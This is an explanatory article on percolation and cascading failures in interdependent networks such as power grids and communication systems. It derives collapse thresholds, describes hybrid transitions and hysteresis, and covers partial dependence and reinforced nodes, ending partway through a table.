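# Abrupt collapse and hysteresis in interdependent networks

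## Networks, percolation and two kinds of link

Interdependent networks are networks that need each other to work. The usual example is a power grid and the communication network that controls it, which in turn runs on the grid's electricity. Since about 2010 physicists have built mathematical models of such pairs. In many of these models, both networks keep working under random damage until the damage reaches a threshold, and then both fail almost completely. Some of the models also show hysteresis, meaning that restarting the failed system requires repairing considerably more than the last small loss that brought it down. Both results build on the older and much simpler theory of random damage to a single network.

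### Random graphs

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes joined in pairs by links. *Multilayer network science* (Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues, 2025) describes a power grid as a network whose nodes are power stations and substations and whose links are transmission lines. In the internet, the nodes are data centres, routing hubs and servers, and the links are the data lines between them. A node's degree is its number of links, and the mean degree, k, is the average over all nodes. A component is a group of nodes in which a path of links leads from any node to any other, and no link leads outside the group.

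Real networks are irregular, so theorists usually start with an artificial one, the Erdős–Rényi random graph. It has N nodes, and each pair is joined with the same small probability, independently of all other pairs. Every node has N − 1 possible partners, so a probability of k/(N − 1) gives a mean degree of k. The number of links varies from node to node. At k = 4, about one node in five has exactly four links, and about 2% have none.

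As k increases from very small to large, the graph changes from many tiny components to one that contains nearly all the nodes. A component is called giant if it holds a fixed share of the nodes however large the network becomes. A component that stays at 1,000 nodes while the network grows to a million is not giant, even if it is the largest.

### Removing nodes at random

Percolation theory is the branch of statistical physics that studies how scattered pieces join into a connected whole. Albert-László Barabási's textbook Network Science introduces it with pebbles dropped at random on the crossings of a square grid. A few pebbles form only small clusters of neighbours. At a certain density the clusters merge, and one of them reaches from edge to edge. To study damage, researchers run this process backwards. They start with the full network, delete nodes at random together with their links,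 and see whether a giant component is left.

Let p be the surviving fraction, the share of nodes that the initial damage spares, and let S be the share of all the original nodes that end up in the giant component. For an Erdős–Rényi graph a short argument gives S. To be in the giant component, a node must have survived, which has probability p, and at least one of its links must lead into the giant component. Consider any one of the other nodes. A link joins it to the first node with probability k/(N − 1), and it is itself in the giant component with probability S, so it provides a way in with probability kS/(N − 1). The chance that none of the N − 1 other nodes provides one is

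(1 − kS/(N − 1))^(N − 1),

which approaches e^(−kS) as N grows. The two conditions together give

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

*A tutorial on networks in social systems* (Brooks, 2023) derives the undamaged case, p = 1, in much the same way. The version with damage is the one-network case of a law that *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) derives for any number of networks.

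The equation has no simple closed solution, but a drawing settles when a giant component exists. Plot the right-hand side against S, and draw the diagonal on which both sides are equal. The curve and the diagonal always meet at S = 0. The curve leaves that point with slope pk and flattens from there on. If pk is 1 or less, the curve stays below the diagonal, and zero is the only solution. If pk is greater than 1, the curve starts out above the diagonal and has to cross it again further along, and that second crossing is the size of the giant component. (Zero still solves the equation in this case, but as Brooks points out, large random graphs above the threshold do have the giant component.) The threshold is therefore

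p = 1/k.

Each link of a surviving node still leads to a surviving node with probability p, so the mean degree z of the remaining network is pk. Someone who explores this network by following links finds, on average, z new links at each node. The exploration can go on indefinitely if z is above 1, but soon runs out if z is below 1.

With k = 4 the threshold is p = 1/4, so a giant component survives until 75% of the nodes are gone. Solving the equation numerically gives these sizes on the way there:

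| Nodes removed | Mean degree left (z) | Giant component (S), as a share of the original nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 98% |
| 25% | 3 | 71% |
| 50% | 2 | 40% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 9% |
| 74% | 1.04 | 2% |
| 75% | 1 | 0% |

In a single random network, the first removals shrink the giant component by little more than the removed nodes themselves. Removing 25% of the nodes shrinks it by 27 percentage points. Later removals also disconnect some of the remaining nodes from the giant component. This effect is strongest near the threshold, where each further 1% of nodes removed takes about 2% of the original nodes out of the giant component, so the network amplifies damage at most about twofold.

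Past the threshold, only small components remain. A surviving node belongs, on average, to a component of 1/(1 − z) nodes, according to a formula that Newman, Strogatz and Watts derived in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*. In the k = 4 example, this average is five nodes after 80% removal.

Network Science describes this breakdown as abrupt, which is accurate in that a sharp threshold separates networks with a giant component from those without one. The word can mislead, though, because the size of the component falls to zero smoothly, as the table shows. In work on interdependent networks, "abrupt" means that the size itself jumps.

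The threshold 1/k is specific to the Erdős–Rényi graph. If every node has exactly four links, the general formula in *The combined effect of connectivity and dependency links on percolation of networks* (Bashan and Havlin, 2011) gives a threshold of p = 1/3 rather than 1/4, so the network falls apart after fewer removals. Networks in which a few hubs have very many links withstand more random removals, because most of the nodes removed have few links. For a map of the internet's routers, *Network Science* estimates that breakdown occurs when 92% of nodes have been removed, compared with 84% for a randomly wired network with the same number of nodes and links. For a power grid, the estimate is 61%, close to the random-graph prediction of 63%. These figures apply to random failure. If an attacker removes the best-connected nodes first, the same power grid breaks up after losing 20% of its nodes.

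### The giant component as a stand-in for a working network

These calculations don't model the flow of electricity or data. They treat a network as working to the extent that it is connected, and a node as working if it belongs to the giant component. Whatever a network carries has to get from one part to another, so connection is a minimum requirement. It is also easier to handle mathematically, since it reduces the state of a complicated system to the single number S.

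The idea that only nodes in the giant component keep working remains an assumption, and the literature is mostly open about that. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, call it an assumption that a functioning system must be globally connected. Gao and colleagues "postulate" that only nodes in the giant component common to all the networks keep working. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, the preprint of the model that started the field, assume that clusters cut off from the giant component stop working.

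The assumption can be wrong in either direction. A fragment of a power grid that contains both generators and customers may keep supplying them by itself, and a fully connected grid can still fail because too much current runs through too few lines. It is also unclear how large the giant component must be for the system to count as working. Artime and colleagues find no general agreement on how to measure a system's health, and list studies in which a network counts as destroyed when its largest component has shrunk to 1%, 10%, 18% or even 80% of the original size. A grid with 40% of its nodes still connected to one another is well above the percolation threshold, but it might not supply its customers adequately. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes an alternative measure, which adds up the size of the largest component over the whole course of the damage and so also reflects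 how slowly the network declines.

### Connectivity links and dependency links

All the links so far have been connectivity links, through which a network functions, such as a power line between two stations or a data cable between two computers. These links can replace one another, so a station with four lines can lose three and stay in the giant component, provided the fourth leads there.

Suppose a computer controls a power station and takes its electricity from that same station. If the station stops, the computer has no power. If the computer stops, nothing controls the station, and in the model it stops too. The two are joined by a dependency link, which means that one node works only if the other does. This link does not count as a path for percolation, so it does not help hold either network together. Each extra dependency link gives a node another way to fail, whereas extra connectivity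 links help it stay in the giant component.

Dependency links can also join nodes within one network. Bashan and Havlin studied this case by dividing the nodes of a random graph into groups whose members all depend on each other. If each node survives the initial damage with probability p, a group of s nodes survives it with probability p^s. When 10% of nodes fail at random, a single node survives with probability 90%, a pair with 81% and a group of five with 59%. The more serious effect comes afterwards, as failures spread through both kinds of link. A node that loses its last path to the giant component fails, and so does the rest of its group. Because the members of a group can be far apart in the network, their loss may cut off nodes elsewhere. The process stops when a round of failures causes no more.

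The model's dependency link is strict. In practice, a control computer may have a battery, and a power station may run for a while without instructions.

### Transitions and hysteresis

Physicists call the loss of the giant component a phase transition, and they distinguish two kinds by how S changes at the threshold. In a continuous, or second-order, transition, S shrinks smoothly to zero, as in the table above. In a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, S is still large just before the threshold and zero just after it. Random graphs without dependency links have a continuous transition. Bashan and Havlin found a discontinuous transition when every node belonged to a dependency group of two or more nodes.

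As a system nears a continuous transition, its working part shrinks, which warns its operators, but a system near a discontinuous transition may still be mostly working when the next small loss makes it collapse.

Hysteresis is a separate property. A system has it if its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions, so reversing a change in conditions may not restore the earlier state. The standard example is a steel bar inside a coil of wire. A current through the coil magnetises the bar, which keeps much of its magnetism when the current stops. Removing that magnetism requires a current in the opposite direction, and a strong enough reverse current magnetises the bar the other way. When the bar's magnetisation is plotted against the coil's magnetic field, it follows one curve while the field falls and a lower curve while the field rises, and the two curves enclose a loop.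 Within the range of fields the loop covers, the field alone does not determine the bar's state. At zero field, for example, the bar may be magnetised in either direction, depending on its history.

A network's behavior can be plotted with connectivity on the horizontal axis and the size of the working part on the vertical axis. As a working network gradually loses connectivity, it follows the upper curve until it reaches the collapse threshold, where it drops to the lower curve. If repair crews then restore connectivity, a network with hysteresis remains failed past the collapse threshold and starts working again only at a higher connectivity, the restart threshold. Between the two thresholds, the same network, with the same nodes and links intact, can be either working or failed.

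Percolation on a single network has no hysteresis loop. The size of the giant component, S, depends only on which nodes are present, so restoring the removed nodes makes it grow back along the same curve. A discontinuous transition alone does not produce a loop either, since a system can in principle jump down and back up at the same threshold. The models therefore need an additional mechanism to make recovery harder than collapse.

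### Where the field came from

Engineers were the first to study the subject. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly set out a framework for describing how infrastructures rely on one another in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). Their examples included the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and the power crisis then under way in California, where power cuts reduced the production of natural gas and the gas shortage in turn affected the power stations that burned it. The paper defines interdependency as a relationship that runs both ways. According to CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, true mutual dependency seldom occurs.

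Physicists took up the idea some years later and made the dependencies much more uniform. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, reproduce an engineering diagram by Peerenboom and colleagues in which oil, transport, electricity, gas, water and telecommunications depend on one another in different ways. The percolation model that Buldyrev and colleagues published in 2010, motivated by the 2003 Italian blackout, consists of two random networks in which every node has exactly one partner in the other network. This simplification made an exact solution possible. Aleta and colleagues consider the work on interdependent networks a major turning point in network science.

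Researchers have since tried to explain why two interdependent networks collapse all at once, when either alone would shrink smoothly to nothing. They have also tried to explain why, in some models, restarting the failed system requires restoring more than the loss that caused the collapse.

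## How failures passing between two networks cause a sudden collapse

Two interdependent networks can collapse suddenly because each node that fails in one network causes its partner in the other to fail, which can disconnect more nodes there. Buldyrev and colleagues developed an exactly solvable model of this process with two random networks, A and B, of N nodes each. A dependency link joins every node in A to one randomly chosen partner in B. The connectivity links within A are unrelated to those within B.

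A random share 1 − p of A's nodes fails first, and their partners in B fail immediately. In the first stage of the cascade, the remaining nodes in A that have lost their last path to the giant component also fail, along with their partners in B. In the second stage, nodes in B that are now cut off from B's giant component fail, along with their partners in A. The stages continue to alternate between A and B until one causes no further failures.

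The nodes that still work when the failures stop form the mutual giant component. Any two of them are connected by a path through A's links and another through B's links, and both paths stay within the component. They must stay within it because a route through a power station is useless if the station's control computer has failed.

It makes no difference in what order the failures happen. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, contrast this with overload models of power grids, where the outcome depends on the sequence in which lines fail. Here it depends only on the links and on which nodes the initial damage removed. (That is a statement about damage, and the model alone does not settle how a real recovery would go.)

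### From the stages to one equation

Suppose a fraction x of A's nodes, chosen at random, remains. Let P_A(x) be the fraction of these nodes in A's giant component, and let P_B(x) be the same quantity for B.

The initial damage leaves a share p of A's nodes, and after the first stage A's giant component holds p·P_A(p) of the original nodes. Only the partners of these nodes keep working in B. Since the two sets of links are unrelated, the partners are a random sample of B's nodes. Their share is x₁ = p·P_A(p), so B's giant component holds x₁·P_B(x₁) of B's original nodes after the second stage.

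By the third stage, A's working nodes are no longer a random sample, because the first stage removed the poorly connected ones. Applying P_A to the remaining nodes would count that loss twice. But the nodes that B has just lost are random with respect to A's links, so A ends up with the same giant component as if a larger random removal at the outset had left a share x₂ = p·P_B(x₁) instead of p. Every later stage repeats this step, with the networks' roles exchanged each time. For k = 4 and p = 0.62, the share of working nodes falls from 62% to 55% after the first stage, 47% after the second and 43% after the third.

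When the cascade stops, the two shares no longer change, so

x = p·P_A(y) and y = p·P_B(x),

where x is the random share that remains in B and y the share that remains in A. The mutual giant component has size S = x·P_B(x), which equals p·P_A(y)·P_B(x).

For two Erdős–Rényi graphs of equal mean degree k, these equations reduce to one. As in a single network, a surviving node has at least one link into a giant component of size S with probability 1 − e^(−kS). At the end of the cascade the giant components of A and B have the same size, so P_A(y) and P_B(x) both take this value, and

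S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

The only difference from the single-network equation is the square.

Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011) derive the same result more briefly, without following the cascade, in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*. They merge each pair of partners into one node with two sets of links. To belong to the mutual giant component, a merged node must survive the initial damage and have at least one A-link and at least one B-link into the component. Multiplying the probabilities of these three conditions gives the equation. The derivation also shows that the initial damage only thins out the networks, because the component's share of the surviving nodes depends only on the mean degree z = pk left after the damage.

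Both derivations require large random graphs with almost no short loops of links. Son and colleagues note that the transition is in general not discontinuous when the two networks resemble each other or when their nodes have positions in space.

### Why the working part cannot shrink to nothing

The diagram that gave the threshold of a single network also explains the jump, with p(1 − e^(−kS))² now plotted against S alongside the diagonal. For a single network, the point where the curve crosses the diagonal moves continuously to zero as p falls. With the square, the curve is flat at the origin. It is close to pk²S² for small S, so it lies below the diagonal for small enough S, however many links the networks have. A small working part cannot sustain itself because a node needs a link into it in both networks, and the chance of that is the product of two small numbers.

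Further along, the curve rises steeply and then levels off. If p is large enough, the curve crosses the diagonal twice. The cascade starts from the intact networks and moves down, so it stops at the upper crossing, which gives S. Lowering p lowers the whole curve and brings the two crossings closer together. At the threshold they merge into one point, where the curve only touches the diagonal. Below the threshold, the only solution is S = 0.

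At the touching point, curve and diagonal agree in both height and slope. With u = kS, the two conditions combine into e^u = 1 + 2u, whose only positive solution is u = 1.2564. This gives

p_c = 2.4554/k, with S = 1.2564/k at the threshold.

Two interdependent networks with a mean degree below 2.4554 have no mutual giant component even when undamaged, whereas a single network needs a mean degree of only 1 to have a giant component. (The abstract of the preprint by Buldyrev and colleagues gives the threshold as 2.445, but the derivation in the preprint gives 2.4554.)

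For k = 4 the pair collapses at p = 0.614, when 38.6% of the nodes are gone. The mutual giant component still holds 31.4% of the original nodes at that point, and then it vanishes. A single network with the same mean degree lasts until p = 0.25. Solving both equations numerically gives:

| Nodes removed | Giant component of one network | Mutual giant component of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
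| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

Up to about 20% removal, an operator would hardly notice the difference between the two columns.

### Proofs of the jump

The stage-by-stage argument assumes that each network's losses are random for the other, which physicists justified by reasoning and simulations. Molloy (2012) proved the result in *Sets that are connected in two random graphs*. He places two random graphs on the same nodes and looks for a subset that is connected in both. His procedure repeatedly removes every node that lies in a small component of either graph. If the mean degree is below 2.4554, this leaves nothing larger than a pair of nodes. Above that value, it leaves a set whose size agrees with the equation.

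Molloy also shows how much of the damage comes from the repeated exchange of failures. At the threshold, each graph's giant component alone contains 89% of the nodes, and the two giant components share about 79% of the nodes. The largest set connected in both graphs contains only 51%. Many nodes in the overlap are connected to the rest of A's giant component only through nodes outside B's, and when those nodes fail, further nodes lose their connection.

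One lemma in the proof gives an independent reason for the jump. A set of k nodes needs at least k − 1 links in each graph to be connected in both, or 2(k − 1) in total. Small sets in a sparse random graph almost never have that many. A set connected in both graphs therefore almost certainly has either at most two nodes or at least some fixed share of the network. A component can't shrink smoothly to zero, because it would have to pass through intermediate sizes that almost certainly don't occur.

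In *The size of the giant joint component*, Jerrum and Makai (2019) give a second proof, which also covers networks of unequal mean degree. They explore outwards from a single node instead of stripping nodes away. That node belongs to the component if it has a neighbour in A and a neighbour in B, each of those neighbours also has a further neighbour in both networks, and so on without end.

### Two cascades close to the threshold

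Under the stage equations, two almost identical cases can end very differently. In this example, k is again 4, and the initial damage removes 38% of the nodes in one case (p = 0.62) and 39% in the other (p = 0.61).

| Stage | Still working, p = 0.62 | Still working, p = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial damage | 62% | 61% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 2 | 47% | 45% |
| 3 | 43% | 41% |
| 5 | 40% | 37% |
| 10 | 38% | 33% |
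| 15 | 37% | 31% |
| 20 | 37% | 29% |
| 25 | 37% | 25% |
| 28 | 37% | 19% |
| 30 | 37% | under 1% |

In the first case, the losses shrink with every stage and die out. In the second case, they also shrink at first. By around stage 15, each stage removes only 0.4% of the nodes, and the system could easily appear to be stabilising. Then the losses grow again, and the last few stages remove more nodes than the previous twenty combined.

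Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, explain this slow middle phase, the plateau, by counting how many new failures each failure causes after one round trip through the other network, which they call the branching factor. At first it is below 1, because both networks are still well connected and a lost node cuts off few others. It rises as the cascade thins the networks out. If it reaches 1 while some failures are still under way, each failure causes one more on average, and the cascade continues at a nearly constant rate. Continuing losses eventually push the branching factor above 1, and the collapse accelerates.

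In their simulations of two networks with mean degree 5, the branching factor reached 1 when the cascade had thinned each network as much as randomly removing about 65% of its nodes would, leaving a mean degree of about 1.75. At this density, removing one node from the giant component of a single network disconnects, on average, one other node. A network on its own easily withstands this because the damage stops there, and it does not break up until its mean degree falls to 1. In a coupled pair, the disconnected node's partner also fails, which disconnects another node in the second network, and that node's partner then fails in the first. The pair therefore collapses at a density where neither network would be close to breaking up on its own.

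The length of the plateau follows from the diagram. Just below the threshold, the curve no longer touches the diagonal but leaves a narrow gap. Buldyrev and colleagues describe the cascade as a series of steps through this gap. At a distance x − x_c from the narrowest point, the size of a step is proportional to (x − x_c)² + d, where d is the width of the gap and is itself proportional to p_c − p. Adding up the steps gives a number of stages proportional to

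π/√d, and so to 1/√(p_c − p).

For k = 4, the cascade takes about 30 stages at p = 0.61 and 15 at p = 0.60, which is 3.6 times as far below the threshold. A system therefore takes longest to fail when it is just below the threshold. Valdez and colleagues see the plateau as an opportunity to stop the cascade with few resources.

### Chance in networks of finite size

In an infinite network, the outcome depends only on whether p is above or below p_c, but in a finite network it also depends on chance. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each at pk = 2.45, slightly below the threshold. Some pairs fragmented completely, while others kept a mutual giant component. The range of p in which both outcomes occur narrows as 1/√N, where N is the number of nodes in each network.

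The typical number of stages at the threshold also grows with the network size N. Buldyrev and colleagues found that it grows as N^(1/4), while Zhou and colleagues found N^(1/3). The two results are compatible because they refer to different thresholds. Each randomly generated pair of networks has its own threshold, which differs from the theoretical value by about 1/√N. If every pair receives damage at the theoretical value, a typical pair is about 1/√N away from its own threshold, and inserting this distance into the formula for the number of stages gives N^(1/4). Zhou and colleagues instead removed nodes one by one until each pair collapsed, which placed every pair exactly at its own threshold. At that point, random fluctuations in the number of failures determine whether the cascade continues, and the average number of stages grows as N^(1/3).

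In *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability of collapse at the threshold. They treated the failing nodes as a population in which each individual has one descendant on average. Most small populations of this kind die out by chance. If n₀ nodes fail at the beginning of the plateau, the probability of collapse depends only on n₀³/N, where N is the network size, so a network a thousand times larger needs ten times as many initial failures to have the same probability of collapse. Direct simulations of coupled networks agreed with this result.

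The process can be compared to an epidemic at its critical point, where each patient infects one other person on average, just as each failure here causes one other failure. As the epidemic spreads, fewer people remain who can still catch the disease, so each patient infects fewer others. This negative feedback makes the epidemic transition continuous. In coupled networks the feedback is positive, because each new failure does more damage when more nodes have already failed.

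### A jump that comes with a warning

The collapse combines features of both types of transition. S jumps, as in a discontinuous transition, but on the way to the jump it falls along a curve that becomes steeper and steeper. Close to the threshold,

S − S_c is proportional to √(p − p_c),

where S_c is the size at the threshold. For k = 4 the constant of proportionality is about 0.65. The last 1% of nodes removed before the threshold therefore costs the mutual giant component about 7% of the original nodes. The last 0.01% costs about 0.65%, or 65 times as many nodes as the removal itself. Physicists call a jump with such an approach a mixed-order or hybrid transition. Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024), in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, define it as an abrupt change accompanied by the scaling laws that normally belong to continuous transitions.

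In *Avalanche Collapse of Interdependent Networks*, Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2012) trace the square root to particular groups of nodes. They remove one random node, rather than a large share of the network at once, and follow the avalanche of failures it sets off. A node is vulnerable if it has exactly one link into the mutual giant component in one of the two networks. When the node at the other end of this link fails, the vulnerable node fails too. Because a vulnerable node may itself be the only support for others, these nodes form chains and branching clusters. Each cluster has a "keystone" node at its head, whose removal brings down the entire cluster.

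As damage accumulates, these clusters grow and link up. With k = 4, removing one random node from the undamaged pair shrinks the mutual giant component by about 1.2 nodes on average, including the node itself. The average loss rises to 2.3 nodes after 35% of the nodes are gone, and to 4.8 after 38%. In an infinite network, the average avalanche becomes infinitely large at the threshold. Growing avalanches are a sign that a collapse is near, and Baxter and colleagues suggest protecting the keystone nodes. They also point out that when links or nodes are added to a collapsed system, there is no such warning before the mutual giant component appears, because the sets that are connected in both networks remain tiny until then.

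A single network can also show this behaviour under *k*-core percolation, which repeatedly deletes every node that has fewer than a set number of links to the remaining nodes. *Possible origin for the similar phase transitions in k-core and interdependent networks* (2023) notes that when this number is three or more, random networks show the same jump and square-root approach. In both models, a node needs more than one kind or piece of support, and losing nodes leaves others with less support.

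According to *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026), the square-root approach arises when dependency links span the whole system, so that each failure can cause another anywhere and the damage weakens the whole network at once. The paper also describes a purely first-order collapse, which lacks this curvature and therefore the warning it provides.

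### Unequal networks and hubs

If one network has more links than the other, the pair becomes sturdier and the jump smaller. The equation for mean degrees k_A and k_B is

S = p(1 − e^(−k_A·S))(1 − e^(−k_B·S)).

Raising B's mean degree from 4 to 8 while A stays at 4 lowers the threshold from p = 0.614 to 0.454 and the size of the jump from 31% to 22% of the nodes. As B gains more links, the threshold approaches 0.25, the value for A alone, and the jump shrinks towards zero, because a densely connected partner does not fragment and so adds few failures of its own.

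Hubs, the nodes with very many links, protect a single network against random failures but make a coupled pair more vulnerable, provided the mean degree stays the same. Buldyrev and colleagues give two reasons. A hub's partner is a randomly chosen node and usually has few links, so it is easily cut off, and the hub then fails too. Hubs also leave more of the other nodes with few links, which makes those nodes easy to disconnect in either network.

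The reversal appears even between an Erdős–Rényi graph and a network in which every node has exactly four links, although the two differ only slightly. On its own, the regular network breaks up earlier. For coupled pairs, the equations of Son and colleagues give a threshold of 0.585 for two regular networks and 0.614 for two Erdős–Rényi graphs, so the regular pair lasts longer. Buldyrev and colleagues also simulated networks with hubs, again with a mean degree of 4, and found that pairs with broader degree distributions withstood less damage.

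Baxter and colleagues studied extreme cases, in which the number of nodes with a given degree falls off as a power law. When the exponent of this law is 3 or less, a very large single network keeps a giant component under almost any amount of random damage. A coupled pair still has a threshold above zero as long as the exponents stay above 2, and its mutual giant component still jumps there, but the jump can be minute. For two networks with an exponent of 2.1, their approximate formula puts the mutual giant component at the threshold at about four nodes per million. They warn that the decline would look continuous in a simulation. It would be continuous for an operator too, so a mathematically discontinuous transition need not be catastrophic in practice.

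### More than two networks

Gao and colleagues extended the model to n coupled networks. For Erdős–Rényi graphs of equal mean degree, the square becomes an n-th power:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))^n.

A node now needs a link into the mutual giant component in each of the n networks. If the initial damage is confined to one network, the same calculation as for a pair gives the following thresholds.

| Coupled networks | Lowest mean degree that allows a mutual giant component | Nodes removed at the threshold, k = 4 | Size just before the collapse, k = 4 |
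|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 0% (no jump) |
| 2 | 2.46 | 38.6% | 31% |
| 3 | 3.09 | 22.8% | 48% |
| 4 | 3.51 | 12.3% | 58% |
| 5 | 3.82 | 4.4% | 67% |
| 6 | 4.07 | none | no working state |

Each additional network lowers the damage the system can absorb and increases the share of the system that fails at once. Five networks with a mean degree of 4 collapse after losing fewer than one node in twenty, while two thirds of the nodes are still working. Six such networks have no common working part even before any nodes are lost.

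These figures depend heavily on how much the number of links per node varies in Erdős–Rényi graphs, where some nodes have one link or none. With more networks, a node is more likely to be poorly connected in at least one of them. In *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks*, Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011) found that coupled regular networks are much more robust. If every node has exactly four links in each of five networks, the system collapses only after losing about 29% of its nodes, compared with 4.4% for Erdős–Rényi graphs.

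The pattern in which the networks depend on one another makes no difference as long as it contains no closed loops, so five networks in a chain have the same threshold as four networks that all depend on a fifth. In a loop, however, a failure can keep spreading to new nodes. Suppose that a power station depends on a computer, the computer on a water pump, and the pump on a different power station. That second station depends on another computer, which depends on another pump, and so on. If the partners are random, such a cycle contains on average about N/ln N of the N nodes in a network. Gao and colleagues conclude that roughly ln N initial failures, or 14 in networks of a million nodes, would bring down almost everything through the dependency links alone, before any node lost its connection to a giant component. The danger disappears if each loop leads back to the node where it started,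 so that the first power station depends, through its computer and its pump, only on itself.

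## What makes the collapse gradual again: weaker dependence, backup and distance

The basic model assumes that every node depends on a partner in the other network, that no node has a backup, and that partners can be any distance apart. Theorists have relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Weaker dependence or enough backup turns the abrupt collapse into a smooth decline. Two networks laid out on a map also decline smoothly if partners are close together, but they are most fragile when partners are a moderate distance apart, even more so than when partners are chosen at random.

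### Partial dependence

Some power stations can run without outside control, and some computers have their own electricity supply. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only a share q_A of A's nodes depend on B, and only a share q_B of B's nodes depend on A. The initial damage again removes a random share 1 − p of A's nodes. When the cascade stops, the random shares that remain in A and B, y and x, satisfy

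y = p[1 − q_A(1 − P_B(x))] and x = 1 − q_B(1 − p·P_A(y)).

In the first equation, the cascade removes an A-node only if the node has a partner in B that has lost its connection to B's giant component. The second equation applies the same rule to B-nodes, which can also lose their partners to the initial damage. If q_A and q_B are both 1, the equations reduce to those of the basic model.

The effect is easier to see in a symmetric version, which Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012) analyse in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*. Here both networks have the same coupling strength q, and both lose a random share 1 − p of their nodes. For two Erdős–Rényi graphs of mean degree k, the working share S of each network follows from

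S = p(1 − e^(−kS)) · [1 − q + pq(1 − e^(−kS))].

To keep working, a node must survive the damage and have a link into the working part of its own network. It must also either have no partner, which has probability 1 − q, or have a partner that meets the same two conditions. For q = 1 the right-hand side is p²(1 − e^(−kS))². This has the same squared factor as the basic model, but p² replaces p because the damage can now hit either member of a pair.

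In the basic model the right-hand side, plotted against S, is flat at the origin, but independent nodes give this curve a slope of pk(1 − q) there. The surviving independent nodes form a random network of their own, and this slope is its mean degree. If the curve bends downwards from the origin, as it does for a single network, S shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at p = 1/(k(1 − q)). If it bends upwards first, the working part is still sizeable when the curve loses contact with the diagonal, and S jumps. The boundary between the two cases is the coupling strength

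q_c = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k.

For k = 4 this gives q_c = 0.5. Solving the equation numerically for other coupling strengths gives:

| Share of nodes that depend on a partner (q) | Nodes removed from each network at the threshold | Working share just before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7% | 31% |
| 80% | 29.2% | 23% |
| 60% | 41.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% (no jump) |
| 30% | 64.3% | 0% (no jump) |
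| 0% | 75% | 0% (no jump) |

(The first row describes the same collapse as the 38.6% threshold of the basic model. Removing 21.7% of the nodes from each network independently leaves 61.4% of the pairs intact.)

Denser networks tolerate more dependence before a jump appears. The turning point is 0.64 for a mean degree of 10. Below a mean degree of 1.5, no coupling strength produces a jump, because two such sparse networks either decline smoothly or have no working part even when undamaged. Parshani and colleagues compare the turning point to the critical point of a fluid, with the share of independent nodes corresponding to pressure. Heating a liquid turns it abruptly into a gas below the critical pressure but changes its density smoothly above it.

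Failures still pass back and forth between networks when coupling is below the turning point. In simulations by Parshani and colleagues, weakly coupled networks also broke up in many stages, but the size of the surviving part varied smoothly with the initial damage.

Dependence can also be stronger in one direction than the other. If all of B's nodes depend on A, the jump disappears only when fewer than 20.8% of A's nodes depend on B. This threshold is the same for all but very sparse networks. For k = 4, A still has a giant component of about 20% of its nodes at this turning point, while B's has shrunk to zero. B can survive even the complete loss of A if its independent nodes alone form a giant component, which requires q_B to be below 1 − 1/k, or 75% for k = 4.

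Interdependent networks can also lose part of their giant components abruptly and the rest smoothly. *Percolation in interdependent and interconnected networks* (Hu, Ksherim and colleagues, 2011) adds connectivity links between the two networks. Its example is an airport and a railway station. Passengers need the train to reach the airport, but if the airport closes they can continue their journey by train. In the model, a cluster that loses its connection to A's giant component keeps working if a connectivity link joins it to B's. When every node has a partner, these links add to the mean degree, so the networks withstand more damage but still collapse abruptly. With partial dependence, the abrupt collapse can be partial. In one case, with a mean degree of 3 inside each network, 0.1 connectivity links per node between them, q_A = 0.35 and q_B = 1, both giant components drop suddenly when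 34% of A's nodes are gone. What is left then shrinks smoothly and vanishes at about 44%. *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) reports the same sequence for networks with hubs and no connectivity links between them.

### Nodes with their own backup

A neighbourhood with its own generator, or an internet hub with a satellite connection, may keep working after being cut off from the giant component. In *Eradicating catastrophic collapse in interdependent networks via reinforced nodes*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2017) call such nodes reinforced and protect a random share b of the nodes in each network this way. A small cluster keeps working if it contains at least one reinforced node.

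The backup replaces a node's connection to the rest of its own network but not its partner, so a reinforced power station still fails if its control computer fails. Reinforced nodes therefore differ from source nodes, which need no support and matter most for restarting a failed system.

With full dependence and damage in both networks, the equation for Erdős–Rényi graphs becomes

S = p²(1 − (1 − b)e^(−kS))²,

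where S now includes the small clusters that reinforced nodes keep alive. A node lacks support within its own network only if it is not reinforced and also has no link into the working part.

The equation shows how much reinforcement removes the jump. With u = kS, the basic model's condition for the collapse, e^u = 1 + 2u, becomes

e^u = (1 − b)(1 + 2u).

The left-hand side is a curve that rises ever more steeply, and the right-hand side is a straight line, which reinforcement lowers. When b reaches 1 − √e/2 = 0.1756, the line only just touches the curve, at u = 1/2. For larger b they never meet, so S has no jump at any level of damage. The mean degree k appears only inside u, which is why the same 17.56% applies to Erdős–Rényi graphs of any density. The equations give these results for k = 4:

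| Reinforced nodes in each network | Nodes removed from each network at the jump | Working share before the jump | Working share after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.7% | 31% | 0% |
| 5% | 23.3% | 28% | 0.2% |
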